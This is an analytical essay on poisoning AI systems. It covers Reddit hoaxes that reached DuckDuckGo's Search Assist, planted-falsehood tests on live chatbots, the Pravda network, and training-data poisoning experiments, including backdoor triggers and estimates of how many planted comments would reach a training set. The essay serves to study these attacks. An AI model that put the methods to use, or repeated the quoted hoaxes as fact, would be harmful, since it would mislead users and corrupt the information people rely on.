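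A widely shared screenshot shows the search "when did trump die of rabies", which is worded as if he had. Such a search would naturally favour pages containing the story. AdNews says that people got the answer when they asked whether the president was dead. That would be a much worse failure, because an ordinary user might well ask that question, but the screenshot does not show anyone asking it.

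### How the joke became a news report

Search Assist linked to an article on WKNA49, a site that looked like a local broadcaster's, and to an ABC News report unrelated to Trump, but not to Reddit. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* describes WKNA49 as a fake news site that appears to run largely on AI and that took its story from r/poisonai. Tom's Guide mistakes it for an official news channel.

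The fake article made the joke harder to recognize. In the Reddit post, which AdNews reproduces, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, tells Trump that Vance's bite will make him immortal and give him superpowers. He cites an article that he wrote in red crayon on a restaurant colouring sheet when he was 14. The WKNA49 version, quoted by Tom's Guide, attributes the advice to "literature Kennedy produced during his youth". DuckDuckGo's answer sounded even more like news, falsely stating that Kennedy had recommended an unconventional treatment.

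DuckDuckGo says on its help page that Search Assist always links to one or two sources, "citing where the answer came from". But the ABC report was about rabies and did not mention Trump, so the answer could not have come from there. A reader who glanced only at the site names would have thought that a local station and a national network had both confirmed the president's death.

It is unclear whether Search Assist also read the Reddit posts. Tom's Guide says Search Assist drew on Reddit, and Exame lists Reddit posts among the material behind the answer, but neither of the two links led to Reddit. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported earlier that DuckDuckGo no longer returned full results from Reddit. If that was still true in June 2026, the copy on WKNA49 may have been the only way the story could reach Search Assist. In that case, restricting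 access to Reddit would have done little to protect DuckDuckGo's users, because anyone can copy a post to an unrestricted site.

It also means that DuckDuckGo's phrase "deliberately tricked" may overstate how much anyone planned. Members of r/poisonai wanted AI systems to repeat their stories, but there is no sign that they singled out DuckDuckGo. If WKNA49 collects its stories automatically, perhaps nobody chose to put this one on a fake news site.

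### DuckDuckGo's responsibility, and Reddit's

Dellinger partly excuses DuckDuckGo because its AI tools run on other companies' models, including small ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. This is a weak excuse, because DuckDuckGo says it scans the web for relevant content before the AI writes the answer, and a model that receives a fake news article has little else to base its answer on. Still, a story in which the vice-president bites the president is implausible enough that a better model might have doubted it.

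Some reports call the answer a hallucination, meaning something a language model makes up. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted in Exame, argues instead that the system found false content and summarized it without properly judging its reliability. He is right about the answer's central claim, which was on the web before DuckDuckGo repeated it. The irrelevant ABC link is a separate error that r/poisonai did not plant.

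Google handled another of the subreddit's inventions better. When Exame searched for "Dr. Poi Sonai", a name that sounds like "Dr. Poison AI", the AI Overview described him as a fictional character and an internet meme. This is what a good answer should do, though Exame treats it as a success for the pranksters because the name reached an AI answer. The Overview also cited a Brazilian site for booking doctors' appointments, apparently because real doctors have similar names. The test doesn't show that Google would have rejected the rabies story, since it used a different claim and a question that assumed nothing.

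Reddit has taken no action against r/poisonai. A spokesperson told AdNews that the subreddit is "clearly satire" and that its posts would therefore not generally count as misleading under Reddit's policy. That reasoning is reasonable for visitors to the subreddit, but people who read the same story on WKNA49 or in an AI answer see nothing that marks it as satire.

### Strength of the evidence

The cases differ in how much of the path from post to answer is visible. The table puts the best-supported first.

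| Case | Text on Reddit | Effect on an AI answer | Evidence for the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rabies story, DuckDuckGo | Deliberate falsehood | False claim stated as fact | Strong, but through a copy on WKNA49 |
| Glue on pizza, Google | Old joke, not planted | Joke repeated as advice | Strong, from the matching text |
| "Dr. Poi Sonai", Google | Deliberate invention | Name repeated, with a label as a joke | Moderate, since the exact source pages are unclear |
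| Peptide sellers | Covert promotion, according to moderators | Claimed | Weak |
| Other brands | Covert promotion, according to Bloomberg and Reddit | Claimed | Weak |

Only the rabies case includes both a deliberate falsehood and an AI answer that stated it as fact. The link between them is convincing because no honest source could have supplied the claim, as was also true of the invented products in the Cornell Tech tests.

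The strongest cases are jokes, partly because jokes are the easiest to trace. A recommendation of a real peptide brand could have many causes besides a planted post, so covert promotion could be affecting far more answers without producing a case as clear as the rabies story.

Absurd errors also get more publicity. People share screenshots of an AI system recommending glue, but they have less reason to share a slightly biased supplement recommendation, and may never notice the bias. Failed attempts go unreported. Nobody has published a count of how many r/poisonai stories AI systems ignored, or of how many companies paid for Reddit posts that no chatbot repeated. Ford calls poisoning attacks "pretty effective", but a handful of known successes is not enough to tell whether one attempt in ten works or one in ten thousand.

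News reports don't show how many people received a false answer either. DuckDuckGo has 0.67% of the world search market, compared with 91.25% for Google, according to StatCounter figures cited by Exame. Search Assist is optional, and few DuckDuckGo users are likely to have asked when Trump died of rabies, so more people probably read about the answer in the news than saw it in a search.

All these cases began on Reddit, so they give no direct evidence about planted text on YouTube or Quora.

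Even for the rabies answer, there is no figure for how often Search Assist gave it. It may have appeared every time someone ran the search or only occasionally. Anyone could have estimated this by repeating the search a few dozen times before DuckDuckGo corrected the result.

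## Deliberate tests on live AI products

A few people have planted falsehoods on the public web and then asked commercial AI products about them. They knew exactly what they had posted and where, unlike the journalists who traced the rabies story. But most of these tests are informal, and at least one was designed partly to attract attention.

### Reddit's test post

Reddit's *Complaint* (2025), in its lawsuit against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies, describes a test in which Reddit published a post on its own site that only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, according to Reddit, queries to Perplexity produced the post's contents. Reddit concludes that Perplexity or one of the scraping companies must have copied the text from Google's results pages.

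Reddit does not give the number of queries or the share of answers that contained the text. The test also covered only whether Perplexity could access the post. Nothing suggests that the post made a false claim, and Reddit presumably worded its queries to find it. If the account is accurate, a Reddit comment can reach Perplexity on the day someone writes it, even without a licence. Moderators would have only hours to remove a planted comment before it could appear in an answer.

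The defendants have mostly argued about the law. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's position that buying scraped data does not violate the provision Reddit relies on, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. SerpApi, one of the scraping companies, said in its first statement that it strongly disagreed with the allegations. It later argued in *Reddit's Lawsuit Is a Dangerous Attempt to Expand Platform Power* that the posts belong to Reddit's users. Reddit's *Plaintiff's Consolidated Response in Opposition* (2026) points out that the defendants "do not even attempt to deny" getting around the locks. The lack of a denial is weak evidence that they did so, because a court deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the alleged facts are true, and defendants therefore have little reason to dispute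 them at that stage.

In July 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and SerpApi continue. According to *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, he found it plausible that both companies had bypassed SearchGuard, Google's system for keeping automated programs out of its results. He dismissed Reddit's claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment, along with one claim about SerpApi's tools. He did not decide whether the test post had reached Perplexity as Reddit describes. He also let part of the case against the scraping company Oxylabs continue, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI lawsuits.

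### The invented paperweight company

*I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results* (Makosiewicz, 2025) describes the most detailed test. Makosiewicz, who works for Ahrefs, built a website for Xarumei, a fictional maker of luxury paperweights. He had the chatbot Grok write 56 questions about the company, many of which assumed something false, such as that a celebrity had endorsed its paperweights. He put the questions to two versions of ChatGPT and to Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot, Grok and Google's AI Mode. He used APIs for everything except AI Mode, so some results may differ from what people see in the apps.

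In the first round, Xarumei's own website was the only source. The two ChatGPT versions handled 53 or 54 of the 56 questions correctly. Perplexity failed about 40%, sometimes confusing Xarumei with the phone maker Xiaomi. When Makosiewicz asked Copilot why everyone on X was praising the paperweights, it invented reasons. Nobody had planted any rumours yet, so these errors came from the models and the leading questions. A false answer in the second round is therefore evidence of poisoning only if it matches something Makosiewicz planted.

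For the second round he added a page to Xarumei's site that denied various rumours, and published three false accounts elsewhere:

- A blog on a site he owned described 23 "master artisans" in Nova City, California.
- A Reddit post by a supposed insider named Robert Martinez as the founder and put the workshop in Seattle.
- An article on Medium, a blogging platform open to anyone, posed as an investigation. It exposed some of the other false claims, then named Jennifer Lawson as the founder and Portland as the location.

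Gemini and Perplexity repeated planted claims in 37% to 39% of their answers (about 21 or 22 of 56), compared with under 7% (at most three) for each ChatGPT version. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap. Both ChatGPT versions cited the official denials in 84% of answers. Gemini had earlier expressed doubt that Xarumei existed, but it now described the Portland workshop as real.

Makosiewicz overstates these results when he calls Perplexity "fully manipulated" and writes that AI chose fiction "almost every time". By his own figures, more than 60% of Perplexity's answers did not repeat a planted claim.

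The Medium article did best. Grok, for example, placed the company in Portland and dismissed the Reddit post's Seattle location as false. Makosiewicz thinks the article gained credibility by debunking the more obvious lies first. That is plausible, but its many specific details may also have helped. He chose Reddit because AI products cite it so often, but he gives no separate success rate for the Reddit post. All three accounts were online at the same time, so the test can't show how well a Reddit post would have done alone.

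Search Engine Journal objects that the experiment was not really about truth and lies. This is largely right, because the official site was as fictional as the rumours. The site also withheld many of the details needed to answer the questions. It stated that Xarumei did not publish unit counts, while a planted source gave 634 units for 2023, so a model that repeated the number was using the only text that answered the question. Repeating it was still a mistake, and the same mistake could harm real companies that keep their sales figures private.

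Claude kept answering that the brand did not exist. Makosiewicz found that it never used the website or the planted pages, so its answers reflect a lack of exposure to them. The test therefore does not show how Claude would have weighed the false accounts against the denials.

### An invented disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eyelid condition supposedly caused by screen time, to test whether AI would recognize it as fake. In early 2024 her team published two Medium posts and two preprints (research papers that no journal has reviewed) about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". One preprint stated that the entire paper was made up, and its acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

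Several chatbots nevertheless presented bixonimania as a real disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström explains that when she described the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conditions such as conjunctivitis and allergies. They brought up bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time looking at screens.

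She does not give the number of questions or a success rate in the interview. The headline of *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease*, a Nurse.org article, claims that ChatGPT diagnosed the disease "to thousands", but nothing in her account supports that number. A careful patient might have had to reject several real diagnoses before getting the fake one.

Osmanovic Thunström presents the test as a demonstration of how text enters training data through Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. But she recalls that chatbots picked up the blog posts "immediately". If she is right, retrieval is the more likely route, since a new model usually takes months to appear. The test does not separate the two routes. Nor does it separate the effect of the posts on Medium, where anyone can publish, from that of the preprints, which look like research.

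The false disease also entered the medical literature. Three researchers in India cited the preprints as genuine in a paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal later retracted the paper, and the preprint server has removed both preprints. The citation supports the Cornell Tech researchers' worry about posting false text publicly, because it happened even though Osmanovic Thunström had consulted doctors and patients to limit the harm and had filled the preprints with jokes.

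### Tests on a personal website

In February 2026, BBC technology journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website, rather than a user-generated platform, ranking the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, invented a South Dakota championship and some of the competitors, and got permission to name the real ones. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he wrote it in 20 minutes and that within a day Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, but Claude was not.

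Germain wrote a second article about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, his interviewer searched for the subject during their conversation, and Google's AI Overview named two of the officers he had invented, one in Portland and one in Miami. This was only one search, but someone other than Germain ran it and got the same kind of result.

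Hardly anyone had a reason to write about either subject. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the hot-dog topic is a flat line, so one page could easily dominate the results. Germain also found the method in commercial use for questions about health products and personal finance. Those subjects are more serious, but many more pages compete on them, so his success with hot dogs is poor evidence of how often the method works there.

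Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to displace Germain's claim by publishing her own article, which put her first in a later contest, but the AI product she tried still named Germain as champion. Germain suspects this was because the BBC and several blogs had repeated his claim by then, even though the BBC article explained that it was false. If he is right, coverage of a hoax can lead an AI product to favor it over a competing hoax, even when the coverage says it is false.

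| Test | Where the text appeared | Questions | Result | Delay | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's test post | Reddit | Not given | Perplexity reproduced it, according to Reddit | Hours | Lawsuit continues |
| Xarumei | Reddit, Medium and his own blog | 56 per product | 37–39% of answers from Gemini and Perplexity, under 7% from ChatGPT | Not measured | Makosiewicz revealed the hoax in December 2025 |
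| Bixonimania | Medium and a preprint server | Not given | Several chatbots suggested it | Not measured | Server removed the preprints, journal retracted the citing paper |
| Hot dogs | Personal website | Not given | Gemini, AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it | Within a day | Google and OpenAI said they were working on the problem |
| Hula-hooping | Personal website | One search by the interviewer | AI Overviews repeated it | Not given | Still appearing at the time of the interview |

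### The Pravda network

These tests involved at most a handful of pages each. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites, is a much larger effort. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The network publishes on its own sites, so it resembles Germain's test more than a planted forum comment. But Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, also found links to these sites systematically inserted into Wikipedia articles, according to Riddle Russia.

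The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, argues that the network's intended audience may be AI systems. Its researchers call this "LLM grooming" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Other writers use the term for both the training route and the retrieval route. The evidence about intent is indirect. The Decoder cites a Similarweb estimate of fewer than 1,000 visitors a day to one of the sites. Such low traffic would fit a site meant for machines, but also one that failed to attract readers.

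In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. It reported that the chatbots repeated the stories in 33% of answers. A few weeks later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found a rate of only 5% in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They used the ordinary web interfaces, with four separate instances of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern. This gave

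4 chatbots × 2 cities × 4 instances × 13 questions = 416 answers.

The researchers read every answer and recorded whether it supported the false claim and whether it linked to a Pravda site. Twenty-one answers supported the claim and 34 contained a Pravda link. Whether an answer contained a link depended heavily on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Questions | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
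|---|---|---|---|
| Taken from NewsGuard | 5 | 160 | 14 (8.8%) |
| Widely debunked claims | 3 | 96 | 0 |
| Details found only in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 (12.5%) |

### Why the two rates differ

Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for using obscure questions designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. Obscure questions probably do raise the rate of false answers, since Pravda links appeared only in answers to narrow questions. But ten of the 13 questions in their own study were narrow too. Even if all 21 false answers came from those ten, the rate for them would be 6.6% (21 of 320). If all 21 came from the five NewsGuard questions, it would be 13% (21 of 160), still well below NewsGuard's 33%.

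The choice of subjects therefore can't explain the whole gap. The wording of the questions may matter as much, because a question that assumes a false claim can lead the chatbot to go along with it, as Copilot did when Makosiewicz asked about the praise for his paperweights. NewsGuard also tested six chatbots that the other study left out, including Perplexity and Mistral's le Chat. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard did not publish its full questions or scoring rules, and that it counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as false. If they are right about the scoring, the 33% figure doesn't measure how often the chatbots repeated false claims.

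Publicity could have lowered the later figure. NewsGuard's report and the press coverage drew attention to the false stories it tested, and each new fact-check gave the chatbots a more accurate source to retrieve. NewsGuard's question about whether Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, produced no Pravda links in April, according to the study's appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*. In November 2025, the University of Technology Sydney published an informal retest of that question and one other from NewsGuard (UTS, 2025). ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both claims and linked to fact-checkers. Retests of stories that are famous for fooling chatbots may be a poor guide to how chatbots treat new ones.

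The 5% figure is uncertain because the 416 answers behind it came from only 13 questions, and a different set of questions could have changed it considerably. It also combines chatbots with very different results. Gemini supported the false claim in 13.5% of its answers, which works out to 14 of the 21 supporting answers, while the other three chatbots together did so in about 2%. Gemini was also the least consistent, with two answers to the same question disagreeing about the false claim 17% of the time.

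### Data voids and the reply to them

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the Pravda links to data voids, an idea that Golebiewski and boyd applied to search engines in 2019. In this view, a chatbot cites a Pravda site about a supposed laboratory in Armenia because nobody else has written about it. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced Pravda links in answers to all kinds of questions, including those about the widely debunked claims.

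This is a fair argument against the idea that the network has corrupted chatbots in general, but it is less convincing against deliberate manipulation. Someone who plants text for retrieval would expect it to work mainly where there is little competing text, so the same pattern fits both explanations. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, similarly argues that disinformation campaigns exploit data voids, and that some AI errors result from direct attempts to corrupt the systems.

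Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target voids but doubt that Pravda does, because it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. They are probably right about how the network works, but a network that publishes on so many subjects will fill some voids without targeting them. A reader who asks about one of those subjects gets the same answer whether or not the network targeted it.

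The links and the false answers also came largely from different chatbots. Nearly all the Pravda links were in Copilot's answers, and most of those answers treated the claim as false or unverified. About ten of the 34 presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which makes it seem more credible than it is. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The other 17 false answers had no Pravda link, so Gemini may have picked up the claims from another site, from a page it read but did not cite, or from its training data. The data-void explanation fits the links well, but the study offers much less evidence about what caused most of the false answers.

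The researchers also warn that exaggerating the network's success helps the Kremlin, whose campaigns overstate their own influence to justify their budgets. They think ordinary users will seldom see these answers because few people ask such specific questions. This is reasonable for most users on most days, but it may be less true of someone checking a rumour they have just seen, who is likely to ask about details that only the rumour's source contains.

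### Conditions shared by the successful tests

A lack of competing sources seems to help a planted claim more than a large number of pages does. Germain got a false ranking into three Google and OpenAI products with one article, while the 150 Pravda sites got no links into 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Xarumei and bixonimania were also invented, and no honest source had described either before the tests. Real diseases still came first in the answers when Osmanovic Thunström gave her symptoms, which suggests that genuine information can limit a planted claim within the same conversation.

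However, a competing source does not always help. Both versions of ChatGPT followed Xarumei's official denials, but Gemini and Perplexity did not. The denials were brief, while the planted stories were full of names and numbers, so a more detailed official page might have worked better. Makosiewicz recommends that companies publish such pages, but he did not test them.

None of the planted texts overturned a well-documented fact, or was meant to. The closest example is DuckDuckGo's claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A great deal has been written about Trump, but hardly any page except the hoax would match a search for when he died of rabies. A question can therefore create a data void even within a subject that reliable sources cover thoroughly, and the person asking may not realize it.

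A harder test would be to post a few false claims about a safety defect in a best-selling coffee grinder with thousands of genuine reviews, then ask a live AI product ordinary questions about that grinder. The answers would show whether a few false posts can outweigh good evidence. The test could also hurt a real company's sales, which is a good reason not to run it on the public web.

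## Experiments on poisoned training data

None of the live tests could show that planted text had changed a model itself, because outsiders can't see what a company used to train it. Researchers who study poisoned training data therefore build their own datasets, train one model with the planted text and another without it, and compare the two. Training from scratch is expensive, so these models are usually much smaller than commercial ones.

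To poison a model, planted text has to get into the training data and then change what the model writes. Most experiments assume that it gets in and test only its effect. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) studied both steps for public comments, though in separate experiments.

### Wikipedia snapshots

Earlier work on getting text into training data focused on Wikipedia. Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages and instead publishes complete snapshots twice a month, which developers use for training. Editors often remove vandalism within minutes, but if a snapshot captures an article before they remove a false edit, the edit stays in that snapshot permanently.

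Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits to 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles could have entered the snapshot. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to alter. They made no edits themselves and expected blocks and edit limits to keep a real attacker below these figures. They notified Wikipedia and proposed defences, such as copying the articles in random order.

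Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) built on this estimate in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the training data for OLMo, an open language model, so they calculated that someone could alter up to 0.27% of the dataset through Wikipedia alone. The 0.1% poisoning rate in their experiments therefore seemed achievable.

The argument is weaker for newer datasets. Graf and colleagues report that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a more recent open dataset. The two percentages may not be comparable, since only the second is explicitly a share of documents. But most of the text in Dolma 3 comes from ordinary websites, so an attacker who wanted to plant much of it would have to target more than Wikipedia.

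### From a comment to a training set

Graf and colleagues studied the comment sections of those ordinary websites. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive, and found comment software on 3.4% of them. Working on saved copies of the pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones that averaged 37.5 words. They posted nothing on live sites. They then ran the altered pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3.

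The program that extracts plain text from a web page kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three filters followed. Simple rules about features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder as English, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together the filters kept 5.5%, so the chance that one attempt ends up in the training set is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%.

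The paper's introduction gives 0.15% and doesn't explain the difference. To place 250 documents in the training set, a number that comes from an earlier experiment, someone would need to attempt

250 / 0.0013 ≈ 190,000 pages.

With the 0.15% figure, it would be about 167,000.

These totals overstate the work involved, because most attempts fail on pages that have no comment section. Only about 6,500 of the 190,000 pages would have one. However, the 3.4% counts all pages with comment software, including those that don't accept comments from strangers. In the paper's appendix, 84,429 of 372,883 comment pages (23%) accept posts without an account. If only those pages counted, placing 250 documents would take about 820,000 attempts.

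The 23% figure is a rough estimate at best. The appendix's total is too large to come from the main sample, since 3.4% of 181,857 pages is only about 6,200. Neither count includes spam protection that runs on a site's server, because it isn't visible in a saved page.

The filters score the whole page, so whether a planted comment survives depends largely on the article above it. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, not very different from the 5.5% for pages with planted comments. A language model also revised the planted comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but survival did not significantly improve. Because the filters discard most pages anyway, the low survival rate is not evidence that they detect false comments.

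The 0.13% figure is the success rate of one attempt to comment on a page. It would be a share of Common Crawl only if someone tried to comment on every page in the archive. Graf and colleagues' comparison of 0.13% of Common Crawl with Wikipedia's smaller share of Dolma 3 is therefore misleading.

Comments get into training data more easily than advertisements, which outsiders also place on other people's websites. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on archived pages. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl doesn't do.

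### Where the 250 documents come from

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would become impractical as datasets grew. Souly and colleagues tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough.

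The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through the training data and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each planted document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then hundreds of random tokens. The attack was meant to make a model write normally until the trigger appeared in a prompt, then produce gibberish. It worked at every model size tested with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the number of documents mattered far more than their share of the training data.

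This is good evidence that larger datasets don't dilute a hidden trigger. It does not show that 250 Reddit posts could make a model claim that the Ostrel grinder never jams. A trigger phrase is useful to an attacker because it is rare in normal text, so little or nothing else in the training data contradicts the planted documents, and the attacker in effect creates a data void. A false claim about a popular grinder would not have this advantage, and Souly and colleagues didn't test factual claims.

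The planted documents were also much longer than forum comments, averaging 1,680 tokens each and totaling about 420,000. A comment of 37.5 words is about 50 tokens, so 250 such comments contain only about 12,500. The estimate of 190,000 pages therefore covers the effort of placing 250 short comments, not of reproducing this experiment.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the trigger would still produce gibberish after realistic post-training. In a related test, they trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this behaviour.

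### From training data to preferences

Changing which products a model favours or which facts it states, with no trigger in the prompt, is closer to what a company promoting a product would want. Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested this in 2024 on models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, with planted text making up 0.1% of the training tokens. The text targeted 50 pairs of products, such as HP and Epson printers, and 50 factual comparisons, such as whether the Yangtze is longer than the Nile. After post-training, the models still leaned towards the planted answers. A planted trigger meant to switch off the models' safety training did not persist through post-training.

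The same study found lasting effects when planted text made up only 0.001% of the tokens, but only for an attack that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers didn't test whether planted text could change the model's beliefs at rates below 0.1%. Their planted text also imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot, which few people would post under a news article.

Graf and colleagues repeated the belief test with lower poisoning rates and more natural text. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data with planted text that promoted Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. The planted text made up 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001% of the training tokens. For each pair, they wrote 60 questions with answers, used 40 for training and kept 20 for the test.

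The researchers compared the probabilities the model assigned to two versions of an answer, one favouring the promoted name and one with the names swapped. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which the version favouring the promoted name was more probable, so a model with no bias towards either name would score about 50%. They ran the test before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training in which a model learns from example conversations to follow requests. The tuning data contained no planted text.

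The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score at the 0.1% rate. "Chat" text has labels for a user and an assistant, "Q/A" text has labels for a question and an answer, and unlabelled text has neither.

| Parameters | Chat, before tuning | Chat, after tuning | Q/A, after tuning | Unlabelled, before tuning | Unlabelled, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 | +8.1 | +17.7 | +9.0 |
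| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 | +4.6 | +19.4 | +7.7 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 | +4.2 | +19.6 | +2.0 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +17.4 | +0.1 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 | +2.2 | +18.2 | −0.3 |

In the largest model, chat-style text raised the preference for the promoted name by 19.0 points before tuning, from 52.5% to 71.5%, but by only 2.6 points afterwards. Unlabelled text, the format closest to an ordinary comment, was about as effective as the other formats before tuning, but it lost almost all of its effect afterwards in the two largest models.

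The small differences that remained after tuning are hard to interpret. Each pair of names had only 20 test questions, so a gap of two or three points could be noise. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, chat-style text added 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points after tuning at the lowest, middle and highest rates of planted text. A hundredfold increase in planted text made practically no difference, which would be odd if the text still had much effect.

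These results are more reassuring than those of Zhang, Rando and colleagues, who found lasting changes in larger models in 2024. A smaller amount of planted text per pair of names doesn't explain the difference. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on about 52 million planted tokens about a single pair, while the 2024 study spread about 100 million over at least 50 pairs. The two teams used different tuning data and different tests, and either could explain why their results differ.

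Even the lowest rate tested represents a large campaign to promote one name over another. The 1.3-billion-parameter model read about 52 billion tokens, and 0.001% of that is 520,000, or roughly 10,400 comments of average length. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, getting that many comments into the training set would take nearly 8 million attempts. Graf and colleagues didn't test lower rates, so it is unclear whether fewer comments would also work. The comments drew on only 40 questions and answers, so each must have appeared about 260 times, while a real campaign might use more varied wording.

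### What rewriting removes

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages as cleaner prose before training on them. To see how this affects planted text, Graf and colleagues took pages that had passed the filters and had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase them in the style of Wikipedia.

Claims that one name was better than another survived paraphrasing in 65.3% of 300 documents. Planted gibberish with its trigger survived in only 1.2%. In a test with harmful answers attached to a trigger, the content survived in 70.0% of documents but the trigger in only 6.7%. Paraphrasing is meant to keep a text's meaning and discard oddities of form, so it removes strange strings and keeps plausible falsehoods. It would probably be much more effective against the documents Souly and colleagues planted than against a false claim about a coffee grinder.

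If every page went through this step, the inclusion rate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.09%, and placing 250 comments would take about 285,000 attempts. Rewriting could also weaken the surviving claims. Only 34.3% of the documents still had the claim in question-and-answer form. The rest would look more like unlabelled text, which had little effect in the larger models after tuning. This is a guess, because the study did not include training a model on the rewritten pages.

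### Larger models and real posts

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested larger models, including one with 48 billion parameters that uses 3 billion at a time. They continued training eight existing models on false statements instead of training new ones from scratch. This is realistic, since developers increasingly update models through continued training, as Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) point out in *Layer of Truth*.

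One experiment showed that a model can reliably repeat a falsehood without consistently applying it. Researchers trained models on 1,000 false statements about each of several countries, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. When tested directly, the models preferred the false capital 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a game, a program with fixed rules then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a country's capital from eight cards. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements.

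Some models also did the reverse, writing the false capital even though they gave the true one a higher probability. Graf and colleagues measured only which of two prepared answers a model gave the higher probability, so a model that scored near zero after tuning could still write some false statements.

Tian and Rizoiu also used real posts from a user-generated platform. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, Facebook users claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. Police said 183 people had faced legal action of some kind, and 24 of them had been charged over deliberately lit fires. The researchers trained a model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on neutral text, three times each. They then asked it for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

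| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| False Facebook posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 prompts didn't mention arson, so the model usually brought it up without a cue. Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183. Others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a developer who searched the answers for 183 would have missed more than half of the false ones. In a follow-up test, passages that described "arrests for arson" produced the false story in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, instead of 183.

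This is direct evidence that ordinary false posts can change what a model writes without a trigger. But the conditions favoured the posts, which made up 1.76% of the extra training data, almost 18 times the highest rate in Graf and colleagues' experiment, and were among the last text the model was trained on. The posts totalled only about 4,500 tokens, so timing and concentration may matter more than volume. The effect varied between the three runs, which produced five, two and eight false answers out of 12.

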